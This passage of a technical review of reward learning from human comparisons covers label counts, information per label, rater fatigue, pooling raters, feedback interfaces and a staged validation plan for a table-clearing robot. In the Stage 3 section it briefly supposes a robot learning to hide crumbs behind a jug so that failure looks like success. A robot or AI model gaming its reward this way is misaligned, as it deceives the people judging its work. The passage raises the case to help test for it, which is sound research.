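*UBP2* (2026) reviews other ways to reduce the number of labels needed. Besides asking about pairs on which several reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did, researchers can train the reward model on similar tasks beforehand, or start with human demonstrations and a ready-made model of the environment. UBP2 starts with none of these, which the paper calls a more realistic test. Merker and colleagues ask about whatever the person's earlier teaching left unclear. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions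 by up to 30.8% when there were few questions.

Some of these savings only shift human work to recording demonstrations or producing the data for a pretrained reward model. Ibarz and colleagues counted their expert's recording time, which at 15 steps a second was about 20 minutes for Pong and 84 minutes for Q*bert. Even with this time included, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

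Most of the small feedback budgets also come from studies with simulated labellers. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research of this kind uses human labels only in qualitative demonstrations, such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg.

In the user studies described so far, participants typically gave 6 to 50 comparisons for each goal or condition. At four seconds each, 50 comparisons take a little over three minutes, so such a study can't show whether a person could give 5,500.

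A few labels can be enough for some methods, and arithmetic shows when that is plausible. Six comparisons have $2^6 = 64$ possible patterns of answers, so they can tell apart at most 64 candidate reward functions. Tung and colleagues asked six questions per task, which could be enough because they had already reduced the table task to four features (the distance travelled and the time spent above fruit, accessories and electronics). The answers only had to settle how much each feature mattered. The Atari reward models started from raw pixels and had to learn what a car or a ball looks like as well as what people wanted. When a paper reports that a few labels were enough, readers should check how much the method's designers had already built in.

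### Why counting labels misleads

Some earlier studies had asked people to compare whole runs instead of short clips. Christiano and colleagues used short clips and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as those studies, but used less than ten times as much human time. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

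Kaufmann and colleagues argue that it is unfair to compare methods by their number of labels, because some questions are harder to answer than others, and that studies with real people should measure labelling time too. But time alone is also misleading, because people can save it by answering carelessly. A better measure combines speed and accuracy. If a rater picks the wrong option with probability $e$, the information in one answer is

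$$I = 1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

$H(e)$ is the entropy of the error rate, in bits. It measures how much uncertainty remains because the rater might be wrong. A rater who is always right provides one bit per answer, and a rater who guesses provides none.

Suppose raters can use a careful procedure that takes 30 seconds or a quick one that takes 10:

| | Careful | Quick |
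|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Information per label | 0.53 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Labels per minute | 2 | 6 |
| Information per minute | 1.06 bits | 1.13 bits |

The two procedures are nearly equally useful per minute, because the quick one produces three times as many labels but the careful one's are much better.

Published figures fit this calculation. Ibarz and colleagues say that comparisons provide only "a few hundred bits per hour per human". Their contractors made mistakes on 5 to 10% of labels, so 750 labels an hour would carry about 400 to 540 bits. Comparing chatbot answers is much slower. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), a small study with five annotators per method, people took 45 seconds on average to make a plain choice between two answers. That is 80 labels an hour, or at most 80 bits even if every choice is correct.

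The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Both options are equally likely to be the better one before the rater answers. If the reward model is already 90% sure, an answer from a 90%-accurate rater adds only about 0.21 bits.
- Errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. If all raters miss the same flaw, their labels carry false information, which the formula counts as true.
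- The error rate is the same for every pair. If a rater is always right on half the pairs and guesses on the rest, overall accuracy is 75%, but the labels carry 0.5 bits on average instead of 0.19, provided the method knows which pairs are which.
- The algorithm knows how reliable the labels are and can use many weak ones as efficiently as a few strong ones. Real algorithms may not manage this, especially with small budgets.
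- The time per label includes everything the rater has to do.

The last assumption often fails. Muslimani and Taylor's sessions, for instance, took far longer than answering a few dozen comparisons should. Methods that alternate between asking questions and training can also keep people waiting. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by collecting all the human input in one pass. A person drives a car for a few minutes in a simulator learned from recordings, then compares clips from that drive. Training then doesn't have to stop for new questions.

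Pressing raters for a definite answer can also inflate the label count. *Residual Reward Models* asked its five volunteers to avoid calling ties and to look at the displayed scores when unsure. Labels decided by those scores come from the official reward function and don't measure what the volunteers wanted.

The accuracy in the formula should be measured against an assigned reward, because retests tend to overstate accuracy and so make the labels look more informative than they are.

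### Do raters get worse as they go on?

People may not keep up the accuracy and speed of their first 20 answers. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) tracked both over a session. Participants checked written descriptions of short videos, and half of the descriptions contained errors. They had 30 minutes to review up to 100 clips, for extra course credit. Each person used one of four methods throughout: answering yes or no, selecting the wrong words, correcting the wrong words, or writing freely. The researchers divided the clips into quarters of 25 and scored the feedback on how many parts of each description the person had handled correctly.

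People got faster, mostly between the first and second quarters. Quality held steady for three quarters, then fell by about 1.1 standard deviations in the last. It fell most for free writing, which started with the best scores but ended below both selecting and correcting words. In the last quarter, people writing freely also worked faster than those correcting words, which suggests that the writers were putting in less effort.

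The early speed-up looks like practice, since quality didn't fall. Either fatigue or the deadline could explain the late drop. Reviewing 100 clips in 30 minutes leaves 18 seconds for each, so anyone who had fallen behind had a reason to rush at the end. People who ran out of time before clip 76 have no answers in the last quarter, so that quarter over-represents fast workers. The researchers also excluded 13 of the 149 participants because their average quality was below 60%, and these may have been the people who tired most. Participants checked facts rather than stating preferences, so the study is better evidence that effort fades within half an hour than of how much the quality of preference labels drops.

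Longer projects show similar signs. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. For two of the three, runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement between annotators was falling fastest. They may have been labelling with less attention.

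But run lengths also depend on the mix of texts. If an attentive annotator labels texts in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long when three labels are equally common, and about 1.8 when one label makes up 60% of the texts and the other two 20% each. This check is easier with comparisons, because the program can randomise which option appears on the left. An attentive rater's choices of side should then form runs of about two on average, and much longer runs suggest that the rater has stopped paying attention.

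The study of chatbot comparisons also reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour with plain choices and 0.03 with its new method. With five annotators per method, this is weak evidence about the size of the decline.

To detect a decline, a study has to separate tiredness from two other changes that happen over a session. Raters gain practice, which can hide fatigue, and in preference learning the questions usually get harder as the agent improves, which can look like fatigue. A workable design is:

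1. Prepare two sets of 20 pairs with known answers under an assigned reward, matched for difficulty.
2. Give half the participants set A near the start and set B near the end. Give the other half the reverse.
3. Mix these pairs in random order with ordinary questions, and randomise the sides.
4. Repeat a few early pairs near the end, with the sides swapped, to see whether people still give the same answers.
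5. Give a random half of the participants a break before the final block.

Since each set appears equally often at both ends, a difference in difficulty can't produce an overall decline. If accuracy declines but recovers after the break, tiredness is the likely cause. With 40 participants, each block contains 800 answers and the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, so a fall from 88% to 80% would be easy to detect. A fall of that size would cut the information in each label by about 40%, from 0.47 bits to 0.28.

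The session also has to last as long as the real job, because a 30-minute study can't rule out a decline in feedback quality in the fourth hour. Paying more may not prevent such a decline, since Kaufmann and colleagues cite studies in which higher pay increased the amount of labelling work but not its quality.

### Can many raters share the work?

Researchers usually get around one person's limits by pooling many people's answers. If 110 participants each make 50 comparisons, they produce 5,500 labels, and nobody works for more than a few minutes. The crowd study by Metcalf and colleagues spread the work over far more than 110 people.

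Pooling assumes that everyone has the same reward function and differs only in random mistakes, which is reasonable when raters apply somebody else's standard, as the Atari contractors did. Pooling also assumes that raters are about equally reliable, or that the method accounts for differences in reliability. It can't remove a shift in mood that affects the whole team, a risk that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calls correlated rater state bias.

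When raters express their own wishes, the assumption of a shared reward function can fail badly. Suppose 60 car owners always prefer a cautious drive and 40 always prefer a brisk one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all their answers gives a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4 points, as if everyone mildly preferred caution. A car trained on this reward drives cautiously for all 100 people. More labels would make the estimate more precise without helping the 40 who prefer a brisk drive. A company that has to choose one setting for every car may accept this, but it is the wrong result for a car that is supposed to learn its owner's wishes.

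Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, give some idea of how much people differ. They asked 46 passers-by in a university building to rate two robot tasks on a five-point scale and collected 4,655 ratings, about 100 per person. A model given only the robot's performance predicted 33% of the ratings. Adding each person's answers to a questionnaire about their education, personality and experience with robots raised this to 56%.

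The researchers conclude that personal characteristics shape feedback. But they split the ratings at random, so the same people appeared in both the training and the test data. The model could have used the questionnaire answers to identify each person and learn their habits. Testing on people the model had never seen would show whether the characteristics themselves matter. Either way, the result suggests that raters differ from one another in consistent ways, and pooling their ratings erases these differences.

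Some methods try to reduce the feedback needed without averaging everyone's preferences together. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) aims to learn rewards that represent a varied group of users from sparse and noisy feedback. It tests this on simulated users who weigh the same features differently, with added errors that change 16% or 28% of their labels. Real people's preferences may not be as easy to group, since the researchers chose how the simulated users differ. As *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues, researchers should also check that the answers reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

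A study can measure how much accuracy a method loses by pooling people's labels if it collects enough answers from each participant to hold some back. The researchers fit one reward model to everyone else's labels and another to the participant's own, and count how many of the held-back answers each predicts. Suppose the pooled model gets 70% right, while the personal one gets 60% after 10 labels, 70% after 30 and 80% after 100. A product that can ask its owner only 10 questions should rely on the pooled model, and one that can ask 100 should learn from the owner. If the method needs 5,500 labels from one person, at least some participants have to try to give all 5,500, because having 110 people give 50 each would not test whether one person can.

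## How does the interface change the feedback?

Raters' speed and accuracy depend partly on the interface they use. Two people with the same goal may give different labels if one has to remember both clips and the other can replay the key moments side by side. Any study of how well people judge therefore measures how well they judge with a particular interface. The interface includes what the screen shows, which answers it accepts, the order of the questions and any messages to the rater. Researchers can change each of these while keeping the raters and the behaviour they judge the same.

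### How to compare two interfaces

A fair comparison uses the same items with both interfaces and assigns people at random. One way is to split the pairs into two sets, X and Y, and randomly divide participants into four groups:

| Group | First half of the session | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old interface, set X | New interface, set Y |
| 2 | Old interface, set Y | New interface, set X |
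| 3 | New interface, set X | Old interface, set Y |
| 4 | New interface, set Y | Old interface, set X |

Everyone uses both interfaces, so differences between people largely cancel out. Each pair appears equally often in both interfaces, and each interface comes first equally often. However, the new interface may teach people what to look for, and they may keep looking for it in the old one. Giving each person only one interface avoids this but takes more participants.

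Interface effects tend to be modest, so studies that compare interfaces need many answers. A study needs about 1,400 independent answers per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 62% to 67%.

The study should measure accuracy and time together, because an interface can improve one while worsening the other. It should also measure workload, because an interface that helps for ten questions but exhausts people may do worse over a working day.

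Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed (where 100 means failure). They then compare all 15 pairs of factors and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times they pick it.

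| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Time pressure | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

This person's workload is 850/15, or about 57. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is 43. The separate ratings are often more useful than the total, since high time pressure needs a different fix from high frustration. But the scores are people's own impressions, and a low one can mean either that the interface helped or that the person stopped trying, so researchers should read them alongside accuracy.

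### Breaking long answers into claims

To compare two long chatbot answers, a rater has to read both, remember them and work out which parts correspond. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested an interface that does some of this work. The language model GPT-4 breaks each answer into claims, short sentences with one piece of information each. The interface shows claims less relevant to the user's question in lighter grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still read the original answers.

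The 160 participants, recruited on Prolific, each compared five pairs of answers with DxHF and five with a plain interface like ChatGPT's. The researchers balanced which interface came first, and measured accuracy as agreement with the labels in HH-RLHF. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% with the plain interface ($p = 0.03$). Participants took an average of 18 seconds longer per comparison with DxHF.

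A gain of 4.7 points is about one extra matching answer for every four people who judged five pairs each. The gain is still useful because, by the information measure in the previous section, an answer at 66.3% accuracy carries about twice as much information as one at 61.6%. DxHF therefore collects more information per minute if a plain comparison takes longer than 18 seconds, which is likely with texts of this length.

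Errors in the labels may also hide part of the gain. If the HH-RLHF labels are right three times in four, and participants' errors are independent of the errors in the labels, matching 61.6% of the labels would mean being right 73% of the time, and matching 66.3% would mean being right 83% of the time. But if the original labellers took shortcuts, such as favouring the answer with more facts, an interface that lists facts could raise agreement without improving judgement.

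The study used only ten pairs of answers, so the gain might differ on another ten. Shi and colleagues also don't explain how they divided the pairs between the interfaces. If some pairs appeared more often in DxHF, differences in difficulty between pairs could explain part of the result.

The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among the 138 participants left after the researchers excluded those with the highest confidence. This fits their theory that breaking up a task helps most when people are unsure. But some participants said DxHF made them more confident, so the interface may have affected who was excluded.

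Shi and colleagues had also tested the idea on simulated raters, whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. Judging answers claim by claim helped the most error-prone raters, but part of this advantage may come from how the simulation scored answers. It gave a whole answer one score between 0 and 1, while its formula for claims adds up many such scores (although Shi and colleagues call the result an average). Adding scores widens the gaps between answers, which makes the simulated choices less random even if the claims contain no better information.

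Another 36 people compared the full interface with versions that lacked either the lines or the grey shading. They rated the full version most useful, but its accuracy was only 1 to 4 points higher. With 108 answers per version, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Shi and colleagues say that DxHF doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or coherence, which depend on the whole text. One participant warned that analysing the parts can mislead someone who hasn't read the whole. GPT-4 rewrites what people read, and a separate program selects which claims to fade, so errors in either step could shift every rater's judgement the same way. DxHF doesn't check whether the claims are true. The study left out questions that need specialist knowledge, so it can't show whether DxHF would help people catch convincing wrong answers.

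### Helping people see what a robot did

For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) first watched 12 people compare videos of a robot arm moving cans from a table into bins. People struggled to decide what mattered. One thought the robot must never knock a can over, but changed his mind after seeing it pick up a fallen one. Another missed a small collision, and a third called the work "incredibly tedious".

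To help people compare videos, the FARPLS interface has buttons that jump to key moments, such as a collision or the point where the can is highest. Charts show where a video is unusual compared with the rest, including in things a viewer can't see, such as grip force. People first compare videos that differ a lot, so that they can settle on criteria before the hard comparisons. Every ten pairs or so, the program repeats an earlier pair. If the person gives the same answer, the program praises them for being careful, and if not, it suggests a break.

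The researchers randomly gave 42 people either FARPLS or a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar. Each person judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats.

| | Plain (21 people) | FARPLS (21 people) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats answered the same way | 79% | 89% | 0.005 |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds | 0.002 |
| "Mentally challenging" (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
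| Confidence in labels (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |
| "Boring" (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.19 | 0.04 |
| "Rewarding" (1–7) | 3.48 | 4.71 | 0.01 |

FARPLS improved test-retest agreement, but people took about 16 seconds per pair, compared with 12 with the other interface. Using the formula for repeated questions to convert the agreement rates into reliability, we estimate that the two interfaces collected almost the same amount of information per minute. FARPLS is therefore more useful when good questions are scarce than when raters' time is scarce.

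The improvement in agreement may have causes other than a better view of the robot. Only the FARPLS group got messages about their consistency, which showed them that their answers were being checked and may have encouraged them to remember those answers. The charts may also have made pairs easier to recognise. Both groups judged videos from the same pool of 30, but FARPLS selected and ordered the pairs while the plain interface chose them at random, so the groups didn't judge the same pairs. A cleaner study would give both groups the same pairs and messages, and change only the display.

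The result for engagement is weaker than it looks because the $p$-value for boredom is one-sided, meaning that it counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The researchers measured workload with a single question, so they could have missed an increase in time pressure or frustration that a fuller questionnaire like NASA-TLX would pick up. They also didn't train a reward model, because they had too few labels.

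Lyu and colleagues suggest that people in the plain group were overconfident. This group was nearly as confident as the FARPLS group but less consistent. In interviews, 18 of the 21 said they had overlooked power use, and 14 said they had overlooked contact force. But neither is visible in a video, so some of them may not have cared about either.

### Comparing groups of clips

A rater who can compare several clips at once may produce labels faster. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* arranges all the clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviour close together. The rater picks two groups of clips, watches them and chooses the better group. If the groups have five and eight clips, the program turns that one choice into eight pairs, so that every clip appears at least once.

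In the user study, ten people with experience in reinforcement learning taught the one-legged Hopper robot to move to the right, once with the chart and once with ordinary pairs, and had 21 minutes for each. They produced 86.7% more labels with the chart, and 10.8% of those labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs.

Most of this gain comes from having more labels, since the lower error rate raises the information in each label by only about 13%. The lower error rate may not mean that people judged better, because they could choose which groups to compare, and groups that differ clearly are easy to judge. The extra labels also add less information than their number suggests, because eight labels from one verdict are not independent. If the verdict is wrong, most of them will probably be wrong too.

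The robots trained with the chart earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained on pairs. With ten people, this difference was not statistically significant. The experts rated the chart as more useful and more efficient but harder to use. Even an expert who did very well with both interfaces found the chart more mentally demanding.

A simulation in the same paper separates the effect of the number of labels from that of the choice of questions. It covered six tasks, with five training runs per method on each. One simulated rater judged pairs, another judged groups that the program suggested, and a third explored the clips and chose its own groups.

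| Simulated rater | Labels given, no limit | Average score, no limit | Average score, equal number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 400 | Baseline | 0.58 |
| Groups suggested by the program | 1,209 | 41% higher (not significant) | −0.003 |
| Groups chosen by exploring | 690 | 69% higher ($p = 0.009$) | 0.92 |

With equal numbers of labels, suggested groups had significantly lower normalised scores than pairs, averaged across tasks, so their earlier advantage came entirely from having more labels. Choosing groups by exploring still did better than pairs, but no longer significantly ($p = 0.08$). The remaining difference could suggest that exploring also leads to better questions, but the simulated explorer chose its groups using their true rewards, which a real rater can't see.

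### What should raters be able to answer?

An interface also determines which answers people can give. The simplest format, a forced choice between A and B, is quick, but a guess between two nearly equal clips looks the same in the data as a firm preference.

Many interfaces add a button for "about equal" or "can't tell". When a rater chooses "about equal", the reward model should give the two clips similar scores, because the rater liked them the same. The method should learn nothing from a pair marked "can't tell", because the rater couldn't judge it. A single button for both answers would teach the reward model that any two clips people can't judge are equally good.

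Letting people skip questions also changes how accurate they appear. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with 95% accuracy, and half are hard, with 60%. Under forced choice, overall accuracy is 77.5%. If everyone skips the hard pairs, measured accuracy rises to 95%, even though people's judgment hasn't improved. To compare the formats fairly, researchers can count each skipped pair as half right. That gives 72.5%, slightly lower than under forced choice, because people's guesses on hard pairs were a little better than chance.

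Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the buttons with a slider, so that people could show how much they preferred one robot path to another. The slider runs from −1 (strongly prefer Q) to 1 (strongly prefer P). In their model, someone who makes no errors puts it at

$$\psi = \frac{r(P) - r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest reward gap between any two paths, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how soon the person pushes the slider to the end. Suppose $\delta$ is 10 points and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A gap of 2 points then puts the slider at 0.4, and any gap of 5 points or more puts it at the end. A forced choice would reveal only that P is better, while the slider also reveals by how much. The method has to estimate $\alpha$ for each person, because one person's 0.4 may be another's 0.8.

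In two studies, 18 and 14 people taught a robot how to serve a drink by answering ten questions with a slider and ten by making choices that included an "about equal" option. The slider answers predicted people's answers to new questions significantly better than the choices did ($p < 0.001$). But the new questions also used the slider, which may have favoured the model trained on slider answers. When people watched the paths the robot had learned, they rated the one learned from the slider no better than the one learned from choices. The slider's extra information may have made little difference because the task was simple enough to learn from choices.

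People found choices slightly easier than the slider ($p < 0.01$) and did not find the slider more expressive. Real answers were also noisier than the simulated ones. Wilde and colleagues set the typical error to 0.35 based on pilot tests, compared with 0.1 in their main simulations. With an error that large, someone who is indifferent would put the slider more than a third of the way to one end about a third of the time. The researchers say the large error may mean that their model of how people use the slider is inaccurate. Their proof that the worst case for slider answers is no worse than for choices assumes that people make no errors.

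*Comparing Comparisons*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes a way to learn how strong a preference is without a scale. The rater sees two pairs of clips, says which pair is easier to compare, and then gives a preference for that pair only. If the pair A and B is easier than the pair C and D, the method concludes that

$$|r(A) - r(B)| > |r(C) - r(D)|$$

The paper calls this a distinguishability query. The rater never has to guess on the harder pair, but has to look at four clips to give one preference. Two forced choices on the same four clips could also provide up to two bits, so the new format helps only if one of those choices would have been close to random. According to the paper, the format should reduce mental effort and has shown promising results on standard benchmarks, but the abstract gives no measurements of raters' workload.

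The format also assumes that a comparison feels easier when the difference in reward is larger. But a dangerous difference in grip can be harder to see than a trivial difference in colour. Researchers could test the assumption by assigning participants a reward function, so that the reward differences are known, and asking which pair is easier to compare. If people often pick the pair with the smaller but more visible difference, the method will learn the wrong sizes for the reward differences.

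| Format | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Fast and familiar | Guesses look like preferences |
| "About equal" | Shows which rewards are close | Tired raters can use it to avoid deciding |
| "Can't tell" | Keeps guesses out of the data | Fewer labels, mostly on easy pairs |
| Slider | Shows how strong a preference is | Slightly harder, and people use the scale differently |
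| Which pair is easier? | Shows which gap is larger | Four clips for one preference, and assumes that easier means a larger gap |

### An interface that gives away the answer

Some interfaces make labels look better by showing people what to answer. *Residual Reward Models* starts with a rough guess at the robot's reward, such as how close the arm is to the object, and adds a correction learned from human comparisons. The comparisons are supposed to show where the guess is wrong, but the study's five volunteers could rely on the displayed official scores when they were unsure.

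If researchers then judge the robot by the same official function, they learn how well the method learns from that function but little about how well it learns from people. The method is also meant for tasks that have no official function, where raters would have no score to look at.

The paper's defence is that the volunteers sometimes preferred the lower-scoring clip. This shows that they overruled the score when they had a clear opinion, but not how they chose when they had none, which is when the researchers had told them to use the score. The score's effect could be large, since displaying scores in the delivery game shifted many choices even though nobody told participants to use them.

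A clean control would randomly divide people into three groups who judge the same pairs. One group sees no scores, another sees the true scores, and the last sees the two scores swapped. Suppose that a share $f$ of answers simply follow the number on the screen, and that people who ignore the number pick the truly higher-scoring clip with probability $q$. Then the share who pick that clip is

$$\text{true scores: } f + (1-f)\,q \qquad\quad \text{swapped scores: } (1-f)\,q$$

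The difference between the two rates is $f$, the share of answers that came from the display. If 76% of people pick the clip with the higher true score when shown true scores, and 46% pick it when the scores are swapped, $f$ is about 30%. The formula also predicts that 66% of the group without scores will pick that clip (0.46/0.70). If that group's figure is very different, the scores affect people in some more complicated way, for instance by changing what they look for in the clips.

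Researchers should swap the scores only on fairly close pairs, because a high score for an obvious failure would make participants suspicious. They should explain the deception afterwards. They should also train one robot on the labels from the group without scores and another on the official scores alone. If people prefer the first robot's behaviour, the human labels added something beyond the official scores.

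### When a better interface rescues a premise

People may give poor feedback because of the interface, even if they can judge the task. Raters misjudged OpenAI's robot hand until the researchers added white lines to the scene. Anyone who tested raters without the lines would have wrongly concluded that people can't judge grasping. Rewording a question can also make a method's assumption about people hold better. In the delivery game, it moved some people towards the assumed rule of choice.

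A feedback premise should therefore name the interface. "Raters can tell how hard the robot grips" is too vague to refute. "Raters who watch a video from the front can tell how hard the robot grips" is probably false, but they may be able to tell if the screen also displays the force. Before researchers give up on a premise, they should find out why people failed, because a better interface can fix missing information, confusing questions and too much to remember.

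An interface can make people seem to have preferences that they don't have. One FARPLS participant said that he would turn to power use when he couldn't choose between two videos on his main criteria. He may care about power, or he may have used it because it was on the screen. Answers based on a displayed number will be very consistent either way. To find out which is true, researchers could show a random half of participants a chart of power use and the other half a chart of how smoothly the arm moves. If each group's choices follow its own chart, the display is creating the preferences.

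Any change of interface may change the preferences people express. To check for this, researchers can collect labels with both the plain interface and the new one, fit a reward model to each set, and test both models on held-back answers from the plain interface. Suppose the model trained on plain labels predicts 68% of these answers. If the model trained on the new labels predicts 70%, the two interfaces probably record the same preferences and the new one does so with less noise. If it predicts only 58%, people are expressing different preferences in the new interface, and researchers have to decide which preferences the system should learn.

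A result from one interface may also fail to carry over because the interface suits only some material. Several DxHF participants preferred the plain version for simple questions. The groupwise chart works best with fewer than 200 clips at a time, according to its designers, who tested it on specialists after half an hour of training. FARPLS needs someone to define the relevant features for each new task, perhaps before anyone knows which ones matter. Companies also redesign their labelling tools, and a small change, such as a new button or a different order of questions, can alter the error rate that a method relies on. Researchers can cheaply detect a change in the error rate by having a few dozen people judge the same set of pairs with known answers whenever the interface changes.

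## What must a study show before the method can be trusted?

Suppose a company has built a household robot that learns from comparisons how its owner wants a table cleared. The designers say the robot needs 300 comparisons, at least 80% of them correct, and that one owner can give them all in two hours. That leaves 24 seconds for each comparison, including the time to watch both clips, or 20 seconds if instructions and breaks take up 20 minutes.

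Testing this claim properly takes more than one experiment. If real owners trained the robot and it performed badly, researchers wouldn't know whether the owners had misjudged the clips, misread the instructions or run out of patience, or whether the robot would have failed even with perfect labels. Researchers can distinguish these causes by running five studies, each adding one difficulty of real use. The least expensive studies come first, so researchers can rule out an unworkable method before spending much on it.

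### Stage 1: find the accuracy that the method needs

The 80% should come from an error curve like the one that Gao and colleagues plotted for language models. Researchers give a simulated labeller a known goal, have it answer 300 questions, reverse a growing share of the answers and train several robots at each error rate. Suppose the company will accept a robot that clears eight tables out of ten as instructed, and the average results are:

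| Labels correct | Tables cleared as instructed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 93% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 70% | 64% |

The robot then needs labels that are about 80% correct. Researchers should also try errors that follow a pattern. Suppose the robot fails when the labeller always prefers the faster clip, even though that labeller is right 80% of the time. People must then also be right more than half the time when the faster clip is the worse one. Researchers should write down both requirements before recruiting anyone, or they will be tempted to adjust them to fit people's scores.

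### Stage 2: measure people against the requirement

Thirty participants learn an assigned reward, with points for stacking plates and penalties for carrying a glass over a laptop. Each compares 40 pairs of clips from early in training, which takes 16 minutes at 24 seconds a pair. Suppose 85% of the 1,200 answers are correct.

If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from 83% to 87%. But careful people tend to be right on many questions and careless people wrong on many, so 40 answers from one person carry less information than 40 from different people. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how similar one person's answers are in this respect. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers' answers, and 1 if each person gets everything right or everything wrong. For $N$ people who give $m$ answers each, the equivalent number of independent answers is

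$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the 1,200 answers have the weight of $1{,}200/4.9$, or about 245. The interval is

$$0.85 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{245}}$$

which runs from 80.5% to 89.5%. The lower end is just above the requirement. Other designs give different intervals for the same 85%:

| Design | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers | 95% interval |
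|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people, 40 answers each | 1,200 | 245 | 80.5% to 89.5% |
| 60 people, 20 answers each | 1,200 | 414 | 81.6% to 88.4% |
| 30 people, 120 answers each | 3,600 | 279 | 80.8% to 89.2% |
| 30 people, 40 answers each, $\rho = 0.2$ | 1,200 | 136 | 79.0% to 91.0% |

Doubling the number of people while keeping the total number of answers the same narrows the interval to about 3.4 points either side. Tripling the questions per person hardly helps, because 30 people can never provide more information than $30/0.1 = 300$ independent answers. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the interval for the 30-person study includes 80% and the result is inconclusive. Nobody knows $\rho$ in advance, so researchers should estimate it from a pilot or assume a pessimistic value. They should also draw each person's pairs from a large pool, since a result from 40 shared pairs might hold only for those pairs.

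The company still can't answer its question from an average of 85%, because each owner will teach a robot alone. A $\rho$ of 0.1 implies that people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If those accuracies follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions, about 28% of owners would fall below 80% and get a robot that disappoints them.

Forty answers measure one person's accuracy only to within about 11 points, while 300 measure it to within about 4. Another 30 people should therefore complete the full two-hour session of 300 comparisons, and the study should report the share who reach 80% accuracy. The long session also shows whether accuracy and speed decline over time, which the 16-minute version can't.

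### Stage 3: repeat the test on a robot that is nearly good

Late in training, both clips may show the same plates on the same shelf, with one stack slightly neater. Researchers can get late clips by saving copies of a robot from Stage 1 after 0, 100, 200 and 300 simulated comparisons. They can then show participants pairs of clips from each copy in random order.

Suppose people's accuracy on the four sets is 93%, 88%, 74% and 61%. The average is 79%, but labels from the last set are much less useful than this average suggests. Under the inverse-square rule for random errors, about seven labels at 61% accuracy are as useful as one at 80%.

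The harm from wrong answers depends on what people miss. If the clips differ only in how straight a stack is, wrong answers do almost no harm, and the company could stop asking after 200 comparisons. If people fail to notice that the robot's arm nearly hit a glass, the robot may learn to do it again. Researchers should therefore report how many points people lost with each wrong choice, as well as the share of wrong choices.

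The clips should also include failures that look like successes, such as a robot hiding crumbs behind a jug. A simulated labeller sees the crumbs and penalises them, so a robot trained on its answers won't learn this trick, but one trained on people's answers might.

### Stage 4: train robots on people's labels

Twenty new participants each train a robot from start to finish, still with an assigned reward. Researchers train three other kinds of robot for comparison: one on a simulated labeller's answers, one on random answers, and a baseline that copies a few demonstrations by the same participant. They test all four on tables that the robots haven't seen. Suppose the results are:

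| Trained on | Tables cleared as instructed |
|---|---|
| Simulated labels | 86% |
| People's labels | 74% |
| Demonstrations only | 60% |
| Random labels | 35% |

People's labels produced about three-quarters of the improvement that perfect labels did. Training on random labels is an important check because a method with a pretrained reward model may do well whatever people answer. If the robot trained on random labels had also cleared 74% of tables, the participants' two hours of labeling would have contributed nothing. The demonstration baseline shows whether the comparisons are worth that time, since demonstrations might take ten minutes.

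To explain the 12-point shortfall, researchers can build a simulated labeller that makes the errors they measured in Stages 2 and 3. If robots trained on its labels also clear about 74% of tables, those errors account for the shortfall. If they clear 85%, something else went wrong during live training, such as labels arriving too late to be useful.

Training results vary by chance, so researchers should train several robots on each participant's labels and average the robots' scores into one score per participant. Twenty participants with five robots each provide 20 independent results, not 100. Training also has to run to its end, because in the crowd study by Metcalf and colleagues, training on people's labels gave better results than training on simulated ones early on and worse results later.

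### Stage 5: use the real raters and their own goals

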